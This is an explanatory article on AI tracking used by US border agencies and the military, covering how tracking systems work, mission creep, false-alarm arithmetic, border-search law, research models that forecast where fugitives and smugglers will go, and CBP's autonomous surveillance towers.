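# AI tracking for border patrol and the military: reuse for mass surveillance, and the safeguards against it

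## Tracking systems, dual use and the rules at a border

In border control and defense, AI tracking is the use of machine learning to detect people, vehicles and vessels, follow their movements and help officers or soldiers stop them. Border agencies and armed forces use it against smugglers, fugitives and people who cross a border without permission. Its main advantage is that a few operators can watch a large area of empty land. The same equipment can also track everyone who lives in the area, so critics worry about mass surveillance, which means collecting data on everyone in a place or population without first having a reason to suspect each person.

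Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) do most of this work in the United States: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which works mainly in the interior. CBP wrote in 2022 that it preferred autonomous equipment because it expected to need fewer people for monitoring, according to Defense One (2026).

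### How a tracking system works

Interdiction is the official term for stopping a person, vehicle or vessel in transit by arrest, seizure or force. An example is a border agency intercepting a person who crosses open land on foot at night.

Tracking starts with detection. Radar picks up movement, a ground sensor picks up vibration, and a thermal camera shows a warm body against cooler ground. These sensors often work in sequence. On the surveillance towers that CBP made a formal program in 2020, radar detects movement and the camera then turns toward it, Construction Dive reported. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) describes a CBP slide in which an unattended ground sensor first alerts a tower.

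A detection shows only that something moved. Classification sorts it into a type, such as cow, person or vehicle. Engineers train a model on images that people have labeled, and the model then gives each new image a score for each type. Wagner of the contractor GDIT told Defense One that one supplier had trained its models on the local terrain, with separate labels for a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person with a backpack. Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people but produces more alerts about cattle.

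The software now has to turn separate sightings into a track, a series of detections attributed to the same person, vehicle or vessel. Deciding which detection belongs to which target is called data association, and the software usually does it by predicting where each target will appear next. If the walker heads north at 1.5 meters per second and the radar refreshes every four seconds, the next detection should appear about six meters further north. The software accepts a detection that falls within a small area around that point, corrects its estimate of speed and direction, and repeats. This is easy with one walker on an empty plain. It gets hard when two people cross paths, or when the walker disappears behind a ridge for ten minutes and a rancher comes out on the other side. A wrong match then attaches the walker's whole history to the rancher.

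Identification attaches a name or an existing record to the track, for example through a face match, a license plate or a phone. Companies often use the word more loosely. In Wagner's phrase "detect, identify, then track," identifying means telling a person from a cow. A long track can also reveal a person's name without a face or plate, since a track that ends at the same house every night points to whoever lives there.

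The agency then needs to know where the person will be when a patrol arrives. Someone who walks at four kilometers an hour could be anywhere within eight kilometers after two hours, an area of about 200 square kilometers, which is far too much to search. Cliffs, rivers and roads narrow the search area, and so do records of the routes that earlier crossers took, which researchers use in work on trajectory prediction. Another method uses a pattern of life, a record of someone's usual movements, to detect unusual ones. It works only if the system has already watched that person, or everybody in the area, for some time.

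Finally, someone goes out to meet the person being tracked. The software on CBP towers alerts Border Patrol agents, who decide what the object is and whether it poses a threat. Armed forces follow a longer sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms, draws on earlier work on military targeting to argue that no single person has full control at any point in that cycle, even without autonomous weapons. The soldier or agent at the end acts on earlier judgments by other people, including the software's designers.

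### Dual use and mission creep

Hardly any of these steps depend on the target being a smuggler. That makes tracking a dual-use technology, meaning it serves an accepted purpose but can also serve a different, possibly harmful one. Mission creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purpose officials approved. A dual-use system can run for decades without mission creep if its owners keep to that purpose.

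Longo describes dual use as the movement of algorithms, datasets, expertise and even categories between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings, during which the line between beneficial and harmful use blurs. Longo considers the common picture of a single event, such as arming a rescue drone, too narrow. "Vulnerability" is one category that can move this way. In a flood, assessing who is vulnerable helps rescuers decide whom to reach first. Applied to migrants at a border or to an enemy force, a similar assessment could identify the easiest targets. Movement also happens in both directions. Armed drones tried out in exceptional conditions can end up in domestic policing, and a flood-mapping system can end up supporting border surveillance. Longo presents these as possibilities to plan for and makes no claim about how often they happen, so evidence of that has to come from actual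 cases.

In practice, agencies can reuse sensors, stored data, models and legal powers.

Petra Molnar argues in Just Security's *Border Technologies Under Trump 2.0* that border surveillance "often does not stay at the border." She gives the example of robot dogs. DHS unveiled them for the US-Mexico border in 2022, and the New York City Police Department announced that it would also acquire several.

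Officials can search old image or location records for purposes nobody had in mind when the data was collected, and they need no new equipment to do it. The retention period, which is how long an agency may keep data before deleting it, therefore matters a great deal. The Mixed Migration Centre's essay *AI, surveillance and the privatisation of migration management* reports concern about such "surveillance creep" in refugee camps in Jordan, where the UN refugee agency uses iris scans to manage aid, but it does not document a misuse.

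Models are even easier to transfer, because they can be copied almost for free. The same essay discusses the Foresight Model, which the Danish Refugee Council uses to predict displacement so that it can get help to people quickly. A border agency could use the same forecasts to turn those people back. The essay describes border agencies' interest in similar tools but gives no instance of one taking over the Danish model. Reuse also has technical limits, since a classifier trained on one stretch of desert may perform badly on a city street.

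Officials sometimes justify a legal power by conditions at the border and then apply it far inland. The US rules on searches and deportation, described below, are examples.

Reuse is not wrong in itself. A thermal camera that finds smugglers can also find a lost hiker, and Longo accepts that drones benefit search and rescue. Using one system for two jobs may also save public money. Reuse becomes a problem when nobody openly decides on the second job, or when the reasons that justified the first do not apply to it. Longo's remedy is purpose limitation, the principle that data or tools gathered for one purpose should not be used for an unrelated one, and Longo wants designers to build it into a system from the start.

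### Base rates and false alarms

Moving a system to a new place can also change how often its alerts are wrong, even if its engineers alter nothing. The share of wrong alerts depends on both the false alarm rate and the base rate. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people or vehicles that the system wrongly flags, and the base rate is the share of real targets among everyone it observes.

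Here is an illustrative example. Cameras observe 1,000,000 vehicles a day, of which 100 carry contraband. The system detects 90% of those 100, and its false alarm rate is 1%. It therefore flags 90 smugglers. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent vehicles, which comes to 9,999. Out of 10,089 flags only 90 are right, a little under 1%. In general, with a detection rate *d*, a false alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*:

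share of flags that are right = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Even if the system caught all 100 smugglers, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the flags to be correct, false flags would have to fall from 9,999 to 90, the number of true ones. That is about 1 false flag for every 11,000 of the 999,900 people who aren't smugglers, a rate more than a hundred times lower than in the example.

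epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* works through nearly the same numbers for the screening of air passenger records. Real deployments show the pattern too. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a face recognition system, later the subject of a legal battle in Wales, that flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals. It was wrong about 2,297 of them, or 93%.

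The whole US land border handles fewer than a million vehicles a day. Figures in Benedict (2026), *Border Security*, testimony for Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), imply about 270,000 passenger vehicles a day in fiscal year 2024. At that volume, a 1% false alarm rate would still produce about 2,700 false flags a day. Targets can also be much rarer than 1 in 10,000. CBP (2026) told Congress that its large scanners examined over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025 and that the scans led officers to 66 undeclared passengers, roughly one for every 258,000 scans. The true base rate may be higher because this counts only the people officers found.

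Agencies deal with this by checking flagged cases again. Benedict explains that when a scan shows an anomaly, officers follow up with dogs, small cameras that reach into hidden spaces, or a search by hand. In the illustrative example, a second check with the same error rates, but with errors independent of the first, would leave 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. That is a great improvement, but second checks require staff. CBP officials at all four field offices that GAO consulted about the newer scanners said they did not always have enough staff to use the machines fully.

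The other remedy is to watch fewer people. If a tip or earlier investigation narrowed the million vehicles to 10,000 that still included all 100 smugglers, the same software would produce 189 flags, 90 of them correct. Mass surveillance does the opposite, adding innocent people and hardly any targets. An alert for "person" may well be worth a patrol's time on open land at night, where few people have an ordinary reason to be, but it would be worthless on a downtown street.

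### Searches at and near the US border

How US agents may respond to an alert depends a good deal on where they are. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and usually requires officers to get a warrant before a search. A judge issues a search warrant only on probable cause, meaning an objectively reasonable basis for believing that evidence of a crime is in the place to be searched. For some brief stops, officers need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard that still requires more than a hunch.

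According to the Congressional Research Service's *Searches and Seizures at the Border and the Fourth Amendment* (2021), officers may carry out routine searches at the border without a warrant or any suspicion. This border search exception also covers places that work as a border, such as international airports. The Supreme Court has reasoned that a country has a long-standing right to protect itself by examining the people and goods that enter, and that travelers expect less privacy at the border. The Court has never precisely defined "routine." It allowed officers to remove and take apart a fuel tank without suspicion, but it required reasonable suspicion before they held an air traveler for a long time pending invasive medical tests.

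Further inland, the Immigration and Nationality Act lets immigration officers board and search vehicles without a warrant for people who are in the country unlawfully, within "a reasonable distance" of the boundary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) sets that distance at up to 100 air miles, about 115 ordinary miles. Within 25 miles, officers may also enter private land, though not homes, to patrol the border. The rationale is that people who get past the border soon reach roads leading away from it. But the boundary includes the coasts, so the zone takes in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, as Forum Together's *U.S. Border Patrol Authorities and the 100-Mile Border Zone* points out. Criminal Legal News puts its population at about 200 million, nearly two-thirds of the country. Some critics argue that a rule this broad needs explicit authorization from Congress.

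Agents have weaker powers inside the zone than at the border itself, because the Fourth Amendment still applies. According to the Congressional Research Service, a roving patrol needs reasonable suspicion to stop a car and probable cause to search it for contraband. At a fixed checkpoint, agents may stop every car without suspicion, but they still need probable cause to search one. A filing in a 1973 Supreme Court case contained an assurance that the immigration service would not claim authority for random vehicle inspections in Times Square, which lies inside the zone.

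The strength of these limits is disputed. In Los Angeles, a federal judge found that roving patrols were making indiscriminate arrests, and barred agents from stopping people solely because of their race, language, job or location. The Supreme Court lifted that order by six votes to three in September 2025 (PBS News, *Supreme Court ends restrictions on LA immigration stops*). In February 2026, a federal judge let most of the lawsuit proceed and rejected the government's account of what the Supreme Court had decided (Mealey's, *Government's Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is 'False'*, 2026).

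A second dispute concerns expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation. The Washington Times (2026) noted that past administrations limited their use of it, for instance to people caught within 100 miles of the border. The Trump administration extended it to the whole country, and in June 2026 a divided federal appeals court allowed the wider use to resume, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Critics see this as a border power that has moved inland. Judge Justin Walker answered that the statute had always allowed nationwide use and that earlier administrations had chosen not to use all of it.

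The Fourth Amendment limits surveillance only if the government conducts a "search." Under the test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search occurs when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Physical intrusion also counts, as when police attach a GPS tracker to a car. If neither condition is met, agents need no warrant or suspicion to watch someone. Protection against tracking therefore depends largely on which kinds of tracking courts count as searches. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court counted police access to a phone's location records as a search.

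## Research that predicts where a fugitive or smuggler will go

In 2023 a robotics group at the Georgia Institute of Technology began publishing neural networks that use scattered sightings to forecast where someone will go next, unlike the phone records in the *Chatrie* case, which showed where people had already been. The group listed drug interdiction, border patrol and military surveillance among the possible uses.

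Forecasting is older than the Georgia Tech group's work. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces research on ships that hide their position back to a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started more than a decade earlier. The Georgia Tech group claimed only that, to its knowledge, nobody had modeled an evasive opponent on such large maps from occasional glimpses of it.

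### Two simulated worlds

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, supported the work together with the National Science Foundation and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. The first paper of the series, *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (Ye, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023), presents better interdiction as a way to protect people from the harm of illicit drugs.

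Real records of smugglers' movements are hard to get. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) describes the available data as partial, noisy and geographically aggregated, and they cover only intercepted shipments. Ye and colleagues instead built two simulated environments and released both as open source.

In the Prison Escape simulation, a fugitive crosses a square map while cameras, search parties and helicopters look for them. Dense forest reduces how far the searchers can see. A run advances in one-minute steps and ends when the fugitive reaches a hideout or after 72 simulated hours. The searchers know some of the hideouts in advance. They can follow the fugitive but not arrest them, because the researchers wanted to study long forecasts.

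Narco Traffic Interdiction takes place on a grid of 7884 by 3538 cells along the Pacific coast of Central America. Airplanes search a wider area and move faster than boats, but only boats can capture the smuggler. The smuggler must stop at a meeting point, which represents a handoff at sea, before heading for a hideout. The searchers know neither location, and each run starts when they learn one of the smuggler's positions.

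Scripts control both the fugitive and the searchers. Until the fugitive spots a searcher, a standard route-finding algorithm, A*, plans the fugitive's path by weighing distance against forest cover. After that, the fugitive runs to the nearest dark forest, then to a known hideout if the searchers are still in pursuit. The searchers converge on a sighting, then use the last two sightings to work out the fugitive's direction and intercept. If they find nobody, they spiral around the last known position and eventually search a random location.

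A tracker following these rules can easily lose the fugitive. *Adversarial Search and Tracking with Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sparsely Observable Environment* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives the fugitive a top speed of 15 map units per step. After an hour (60 steps) out of sight, the fugitive could be up to 900 units away in any direction. That circle covers about 2.5 million square units (π × 900²), or about 43% of the map's 5.9 million. After two hours, a fugitive who started in the middle could be anywhere on the map.

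The test is harder than most real searches on foot. The map represents 51 by 51 kilometers, so 15 units a minute is about 19 kilometers an hour, a speed only a strong runner could keep up for an hour. At a walking speed of 4 kilometers an hour, the circle would cover only about 2% of the map.

### GrAMMI: a forecast with several destinations

The simplest way to represent a lost target is a bell curve around its last known position, and *Polar Coordinate-based Differential Evolution for Moving Target Search Using Vision Sensor* (2026) still uses one as the starting point for a drone search. A bell curve ignores where the target wants to go. Older tracking methods such as the Kalman filter add a model of how the target moves, but someone has to know that model beforehand. Ye and colleagues designed a network called GrAMMI (Graph based Adversarial Modeling with Mutual Information) to learn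 the model from examples.

One of GrAMMI's four parts is a network that reads the detection history, the list of places and times at which any searcher saw the target. Ye and colleagues assume that every sighting is accurate and that all searchers learn of it immediately.

A second network processes the searchers' past locations. For each searcher, a recurrent network (a type that processes a sequence one item at a time) condenses the recent path into a list of numbers. A graph neural network then treats the searchers as connected points and updates each one's numbers with a weighted sum of its neighbors' numbers. This is meant to help the model learn from empty searches. If a helicopter crosses a valley and finds nobody, the target is less likely to be there. Ye and colleagues made this part optional because another country might report a sighting of a smuggler but refuse to disclose where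 its observer was.

The third part turns this information into a forecast. Suppose the fugitive could be heading for a hideout in the north or one in the east. A single best guess would fall somewhere between them, where the fugitive is unlikely to be. GrAMMI produces a mixture of Gaussians, which is a set of bell curves on the map, each with its own weight:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ πₖ · N(*y*; μₖ, Σₖ)

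Here *x* is everything the searchers know, and *y* is the target's position at the chosen time. Each bell curve *k* has a center μₖ, a shape Σₖ and a weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The same decoder network produces all the curves, using a code ω that specifies which one to produce.

Nothing so far prevents all the curves from landing on the same spot. The fourth network therefore takes a predicted position and estimates which code ω produced it. It can only do this well if the curves differ. Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

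*L* = −E[log *p*(*y* | *x*)] − λ · *I*(ω; *e*, *y*)

The first term falls when the forecast puts more probability on the target's true position. In the second, *I* is the mutual information, or how much the position *y* and the encoded history *e* reveal about the code ω, and λ weights this term. Ye and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, but they describe it elsewhere as a negative log-likelihood, and training only makes sense with the minus sign. Because exact mutual information is hard to compute, they maximize a lower bound on it, which rises as the fourth network gets better at recovering the right code.

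The researchers simulated 450 runs for each of five datasets, using 300 for training and 50 for the final test. They varied how far the searchers could see, so the share of time steps with a sighting ranged from 12.9% to 63.1% in Prison Escape. It was 13.8% and 31.5% in the two smuggling datasets.

GrAMMI's log-likelihood was 31.68% higher on average than that of earlier methods, with a gain of 40.54% in Prison Escape and 18.39% in the smuggling world. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the true position, so higher is better. But percentage gains in log-likelihood are hard to interpret because they depend on the unit of distance. If the group had measured the map in kilometers instead of as a square with sides of length 1, every Prison Escape score would be about 7.9 lower, many would be negative, and the 40.54% would change.

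The results look more modest when measured by distance. On the Prison Escape dataset with the fewest sightings, the full model's predictions of the fugitive's position an hour ahead were off by an average of 0.107 of the map's width, or about 5.5 kilometers. The best earlier method was off by about 6.1 kilometers.

The four parts contributed unequally. Much of the improvement came from having one decoder draw all the curves. The mutual-information term helped mostly with the target's current position and had less effect on longer forecasts. Adding the searchers' own paths gave mixed results, and on the dataset with the fewest sightings it made the estimate of the current position worse. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because that dataset's map is so large that a search that finds nothing rules out very little.

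### CADENCE: whole paths and several targets

Each GrAMMI network tracks one target and forecasts its location at one future time, so searchers who want forecasts for both one and two hours ahead need two networks. The group's next system, CADENCE, removed both limits. *Diffusion Models for Multi-target Adversarial Tracking* (Ye, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) describes CADENCE, which is built on diffusion, a technique that became popular for generating images.

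During training, the program takes a real path from the simulator and adds random noise to it. A network then learns to estimate the noise:

loss = mean squared error between ε and ε_θ(√ᾱ · τ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, *i*)

In this formula τ is the true path, ε the noise, ε_θ the network's estimate of it, and ᾱ the setting that determines how much of the path remains at noise level *i*. To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the past sightings as a guide. If a searcher can currently see the target, the program overwrites the start of the path with the known position after every step. The result is one complete, plausible path. Ye and colleagues generated 30 paths for each forecast, and the fugitive is most likely to be where many of them run close together.

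They also corrected each path as it was generated, pushing it away from mountains and keeping consecutive points close together. This correction reduced the share of predicted positions inside a mountain from 5% to 0.641%.

CADENCE generates the paths of several targets side by side and passes information between them, so a forecast can include two smugglers who meet before going on together. Tracking several targets also requires data association, which means working out which target each sighting belongs to. In a test with three targets, Ye and colleagues trained one version that was given this information and another that was not. The second version had larger errors, especially for the near future. The gap narrowed further ahead because every target's path ends at one of the same few hideouts. The test was easier than the others in one respect, since nobody was chasing the targets and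 the program picked 10–12% of time steps at random to serve as sightings.

With a single target, CADENCE's average error was 9.2% lower than the earlier Gaussian mixture models'. The table converts the group's Prison Escape results into kilometers, assuming every error is a fraction of the 51-kilometer map. The GrAMMI figures are for the version without the searchers' paths.

| Time steps with a sighting | Model | Error now | Error 1 hour ahead | Error 2 hours ahead |
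|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | GrAMMI | 3.1 km | 5.6 km | 8.3 km |
| 12.9% | CADENCE | 2.9 km | 5.1 km | 7.9 km |
| 44.0% | GrAMMI | 2.5 km | 5.6 km | 8.5 km |
| 44.0% | CADENCE | 2.3 km | 5.3 km | 7.8 km |
| 63.1% | GrAMMI | 0.8 km | 4.7 km | 8.3 km |
| 63.1% | CADENCE | 0.9 km | 4.0 km | 6.0 km |

More sightings greatly improve estimates of a fugitive's current position but help forecasts much less. CADENCE's error an hour ahead grows only from 4.0 to 5.1 kilometers when the share of time steps with a sighting falls from 63.1% to 12.9%. Forecasts that far ahead probably depend more on what the model has learned about fugitives' habits and destinations than on the latest sighting.

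### A search team that uses the forecast

Wu and colleagues studied whether forecasts would help searchers find the fugitive more often. They used a simpler forecaster with two branches. One learns from earlier runs where fugitives tend to be, given their starting point and the time since they left. The other projects the fugitive's path from the last sighting in a straight line at constant speed. A small network sets the weight of each branch, and the forecast is again a set of bell curves, this time eight.

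Each searcher receives these curves, its teammates' positions and the locations of the known hideouts. The team then trains by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that here rewards the program for detecting the fugitive. Each searcher acts on its own information, but during training the software scores its moves using what the whole team saw and did.

Over 50 test runs, the trained team reached a detection rate of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for hand-written search rules. The abstract gives the gain as 46%, but 0.84 is about 62% more than 0.52. Teams trained without a forecaster reached 0.11 or less, probably because they rarely found the fugitive and so had little to learn from.

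The forecast was of little use without the training. When Wu and colleagues gave it to searchers that always went wherever the probability was highest, the detection rate was 0.38, lower than with the ordinary search rules. A police force that bought such a forecaster and sent every patrol to the most probable location might do no better than before.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on small robots in a laboratory arena, with a circle projected onto the floor in place of the helicopter. The robots using hand-written rules went around the wrong side of an obstacle and lost the fugitive, while the trained team followed it to the hideout. None of the three 2023 papers reports a trial with an agency or with real sightings. The lab also trained simulated evaders in both worlds. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Diffusion-Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Motion Planning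 in Adversarial Multi-agent Games* as a help in developing countermeasures.

### Forecasts without training data, and forecasts for real ships

The Georgia Tech models learned the behavior written into the scripts, so their forecasts will suffer if real fugitives do not run for the nearest dark forest. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) presents a method that avoids this problem because it needs no training. The Office of Naval Research funded this work too, together with the defense company Saab.

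Their method starts from a list of places where the target might be going and assumes that people tend to take short routes. For each step the target takes, it calculates the detour relative to each possible destination:

detour = length of the step + distance left afterwards − distance left before

The probability of a step is proportional to exp(−α × detour), where α is high for someone who sticks to the shortest path and low for someone who wanders. Suppose a person is 10 kilometers from a farmhouse. If they walk one kilometer straight toward it, they have 9 left, so the detour is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If they walk one kilometer directly away, they have 11 left, so the detour is 1 + 11 − 10 = 2. With α = 1 per kilometer, exp(−2) is about 0.14, so the step away is roughly seven times as likely for someone heading to a destination straight ahead as for someone heading to the farmhouse.

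The method combines such comparisons over time using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. It estimates α from the target's own movements and allows for a sudden change of destination. It then simulates many onward paths and counts how often they pass through each part of the map. It can repeat these steps about 547 times a second, and Yin and colleagues demonstrated it on a flying drone and a four-legged robot. It needs a list of possible destinations and a steady stream of observations.

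Bavikadi and colleagues worked on finding real ships that stop broadcasting their position. Ships broadcast it through a transponder, the automatic identification system, which some captains switch off before doing something illegal. Their program extracts rules about normal behavior from past voyages, such as how a ship moves near a port or when it changes speed. It then scores regions of the sea by how well a visit there would fit these rules and gives analysts the few highest-scoring regions to search.

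In tests on the Black Sea, the method had 157% higher recall than the machine-learning alternatives when both could search 30 square kilometers. Recall is the share of the ship's hidden positions that fell inside the suggested regions. The alternatives were reliable for less than an hour ahead, while this method could predict further ahead. Bavikadi and colleagues describe ongoing work to put it on an operational platform for analysts, so it is closer to real use than any of the Georgia Tech systems.

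Other recent work concerns the pursuer's movements. *MATT-Diff* (2025) uses diffusion to steer a moving sensor that follows several targets, and *Diffusion Policy with Bayesian Expert Selection for Active Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) adds an explicit choice between exploring, following known targets and finding lost ones. The drone in *Future-Aware Flow Planning for Safe UAV Target Following* (2026) uses several possible future paths of its target, each with a confidence score, to prepare for a turn before the target makes it. *R2PS* (2025) looks for pursuit strategies that work against the worst-case evader even when the pursuers cannot always see it.

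### Could the same models track a whole population?

GrAMMI's inputs are positions, times and types of searcher, and its loss function does not account for guilt. The target is an adversary only in the scripts that generated the training runs. If someone trained the same code on records of commuters instead, it would learn their habits.

Researchers already apply related models to people who are not suspected of anything. *Diffusion^2* (2025) uses diffusion to predict pedestrians' paths from a brief observation. Unlike CADENCE, it also reconstructs the path a pedestrian probably took before coming into view. That matters for surveillance because an investigator may care more about where someone came from than where they are going.

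Still, nobody could expect the published models to give useful results in a real city. They learned the geography of a fictional map, with fictional hideouts and fugitives who follow a script. They also need cueing, meaning information about which target to follow and where it was. The smuggling runs begin only after the searchers have learned a position for the target, and even the dataset with the fewest sightings has one about every eight time steps.

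At that rate of one sighting per person every eight minutes, sensors in a town of 100,000 would produce about 18 million sightings a day. Software would have to match each one to the right person, whereas CADENCE handled three targets and did worse without data on which target each sighting came from. Mass surveillance would therefore require dense sensors and an identifier, such as a phone or license plate, that links each sighting to a person. The operator would also need stored movement histories to train the model and a list of each person's likely destinations. That list would reveal a good deal about someone's private life even before the model predicted anything.

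A government that had all this would already be running a mass surveillance system. It would have plenty of sightings, so it might not need a forecast from sparse ones, and it could flag unusual journeys from stored license plate records with much simpler methods. This is a fair point in support of the view that the Georgia Tech work has little to do with mass surveillance.

The opposite argument is that forecasting lets an agency cover a region with fewer cameras, if a model predicts nearly as well from one sighting in eight time steps as from five. The errors in the table limit this argument to open country. An average error of 5 kilometers may be good enough for a helicopter crew over an empty desert, but a circle of that radius covers about 80 square kilometers, which in a city could contain several hundred thousand people.

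Yin and colleagues' method weakens one of the obstacles because it needs no training data. Bavikadi and colleagues' program weakens another because it can learn from a single earlier voyage, reaching a precision of 0.62, about as good as with the full history. Unlike people, however, ships routinely announce their positions, and a sea lane has far fewer possible destinations than a town.

The forecast also doesn't determine what the pursuers do when they arrive. In the Pacific simulation, a boat captures the smuggler, but a real navy could use the same prediction to plan a boarding or an attack like the US strikes on suspected drug boats.

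### Safeguards that researchers can choose

Ye and colleagues end their paper with a section on limitations, all of them technical. GrAMMI cannot forecast several moments at once, the scripted fugitives could be cleverer, and the model lacks information about terrain and sensor errors. The limitations section on CADENCE covers similar matters, such as the time it takes to generate paths. Neither section discusses who might use the system or whom they might track with it.

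*Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (Aghazadeh, Malekzadeh and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, plans drone routes from a map of how important each area is. It designs flights so that, over a long period, the share of time a drone spends over each area matches that area's importance. The planner never receives an individual's position, and it does not change the route in response to what the drone observes.

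Aghazadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their broader impacts statement that the technique could serve "surveillance or persistent monitoring without consent." They say the risk is limited because the system works from aggregate densities and gets no live information about anyone's location, and because they do not release trained models of real places.

The lack of a model for a real city offers little protection. The researchers plan to publish the code, and training took only 12 to 25 minutes per experiment, so anyone with a map of a real city could produce such a model within hours.

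Planning from aggregate densities is a more serious safeguard, because a planner that receives no individual positions cannot follow an individual. But an agency could have built the density map from individual tracks, and the drone's camera can still record everyone it passes over. If nearly all of the map's weight is on one migrant camp, the people there are also under constant observation, even though the plan uses only aggregate data.

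Aghazadeh and colleagues were answering the author checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, so comparing their paper with Georgia Tech's needs some care. Under the checklist's guidelines, foundational researchers are not expected to discuss harmful uses, but they should point out any direct path to one. By that standard, the GrAMMI paper needed such a statement at least as much as theirs did, because GrAMMI's developers named border patrol and military surveillance as motivations.

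Whatever their reasons, Ye and colleagues protected privacy by training on simulated fugitives, so their open-source release exposes nobody's movements. Releasing a model trained on real phone or vehicle records, or the records themselves, could expose people's movements. Withholding code offers much less protection, because a competent engineer could rebuild a method like Yin and colleagues' from the paper, which describes it in a few equations.

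Agencies can also plan patrols without tracking individual people or vessels. *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects* (2026) models the drug trade as flows between countries and assumes that traffickers choose routes with the lowest total risk of interception. The paper checks the model against seizures, since the flow along a route should exceed what police seized there. An agency could use such a model to decide where to station ships, but a crew that has to intercept a particular boat would still need to track it.

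Researchers could also limit how long a tracker keeps its estimate of a target that it can no longer see. *MATT-Diff* discards that estimate abruptly. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests more advanced estimation methods. Discarding the estimate quickly helps privacy, much like a very short data retention period, but it would be a serious defect in a search for a lost child. A designer could make the retention time adjustable, long for named emergencies and short for everything else, but an agency that runs the software on its own computers could change the setting at any time.

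## AI surveillance towers on the US borders

CBP does much of its tracking of people from towers on the US borders. It has about 800 towers there and plans to have 2,300 by March 2034, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). They belong to the Integrated Surveillance Towers program, which DHS created in March 2022 by merging four older tower systems. CBP uses them to spot people and vehicles crossing between official entry points, mostly on open land, but some also overlook towns.

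### What makes a tower autonomous

Older towers send video to Border Patrol stations, where someone has to watch it. Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* describes a single agent facing nearly a dozen monitors that cover hundreds of miles of desert. Few people can concentrate on that for long. Texas spent $5 million on border cameras in 2006 and invited the public to watch the footage online, but visits to the website fell steadily, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*.

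Autonomous towers don't need someone watching continuously, because their software takes each detection from the radar cue through classification and tracking to an alert. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has quoted CBP's internal privacy analysis of these towers, in which CBP writes that the system can tell humans, animals and vehicles apart "without operator intervention" and that it sends operators the location and images. An agent reviewing these alerts can dismiss a cow that the model labeled as a person, but may never be shown a person whom the model labeled as a cow.

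The newest towers do the classification on site. GDIT, General Dynamics' information technology arm, put enough computing power into its latest model that the tower doesn't have to transmit full video and can use a satellite link. It runs on solar power, while the older towers burn diesel and a contractor has to refuel them every couple of days. Both changes should make it easier to place towers in remote areas. The towers are 120 or 180 feet tall and cover six to ten miles, depending on the terrain.

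Under U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), CBP may not spend the section's money on towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has tested them and accepted that they deliver "autonomous capabilities." The act defines "autonomous" as a system designed to use AI "or other algorithms" to accurately detect objects of interest, identify them and track them in real time, so that it can adjust its operation without continuous human control. The definition does not require a model that learns from data or set a numerical threshold for "accurately," so in practice a tower is autonomous if it passes CBP's test.

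CBP officials told GAO that they expect the tower program to receive about $1 billion. The $6 billion that news reports sometimes give for towers is roughly the total for the whole funding section, which also covers drug enforcement and events that commemorate border security.

The Intercept (2025) was only partly right that the autonomy clause would entrench Anduril, a defense company that already dominated the market for these towers. Anduril received more than $360 million from DHS in December 2025. But Rodney Scott, the head of CBP, told lawmakers in April 2026 that four vendors had passed the autonomy test, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. GDIT announced its certification on April 22, as Intelligence Community News reported in *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*.

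### From SBInet to Anduril

The US government has been trying to automate border surveillance since the 1990s. Its most expensive failure was SBInet, a system of towers and ground sensors for which Congress appropriated roughly $1.5 billion between 2006 and 2011. DHS canceled it because of its cost and technical problems. Some of its ground sensors could not tell a person's footsteps from an animal's, according to Coda Story. The DHS inspector general, quoted by EFF, found that an earlier camera program produced few apprehensions for its number of detections and took up staff time with false leads. Both systems could detect movement but could not reliably identify what caused it, which AI vendors now promise to do.

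In 2014 the Obama administration gave Elbit Systems, an Israeli defense company, a $145 million contract for 50 towers across southern Arizona. These Integrated Fixed Towers combine radar with cameras. Anduril won its main CBP contract in 2020. As of December 2021, it had a contract to place 200 towers in Texas, New Mexico and California, according to *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), a magazine history of the "smart wall." Joe Biden had campaigned on high-tech border protection, and both parties have supported the spending since.

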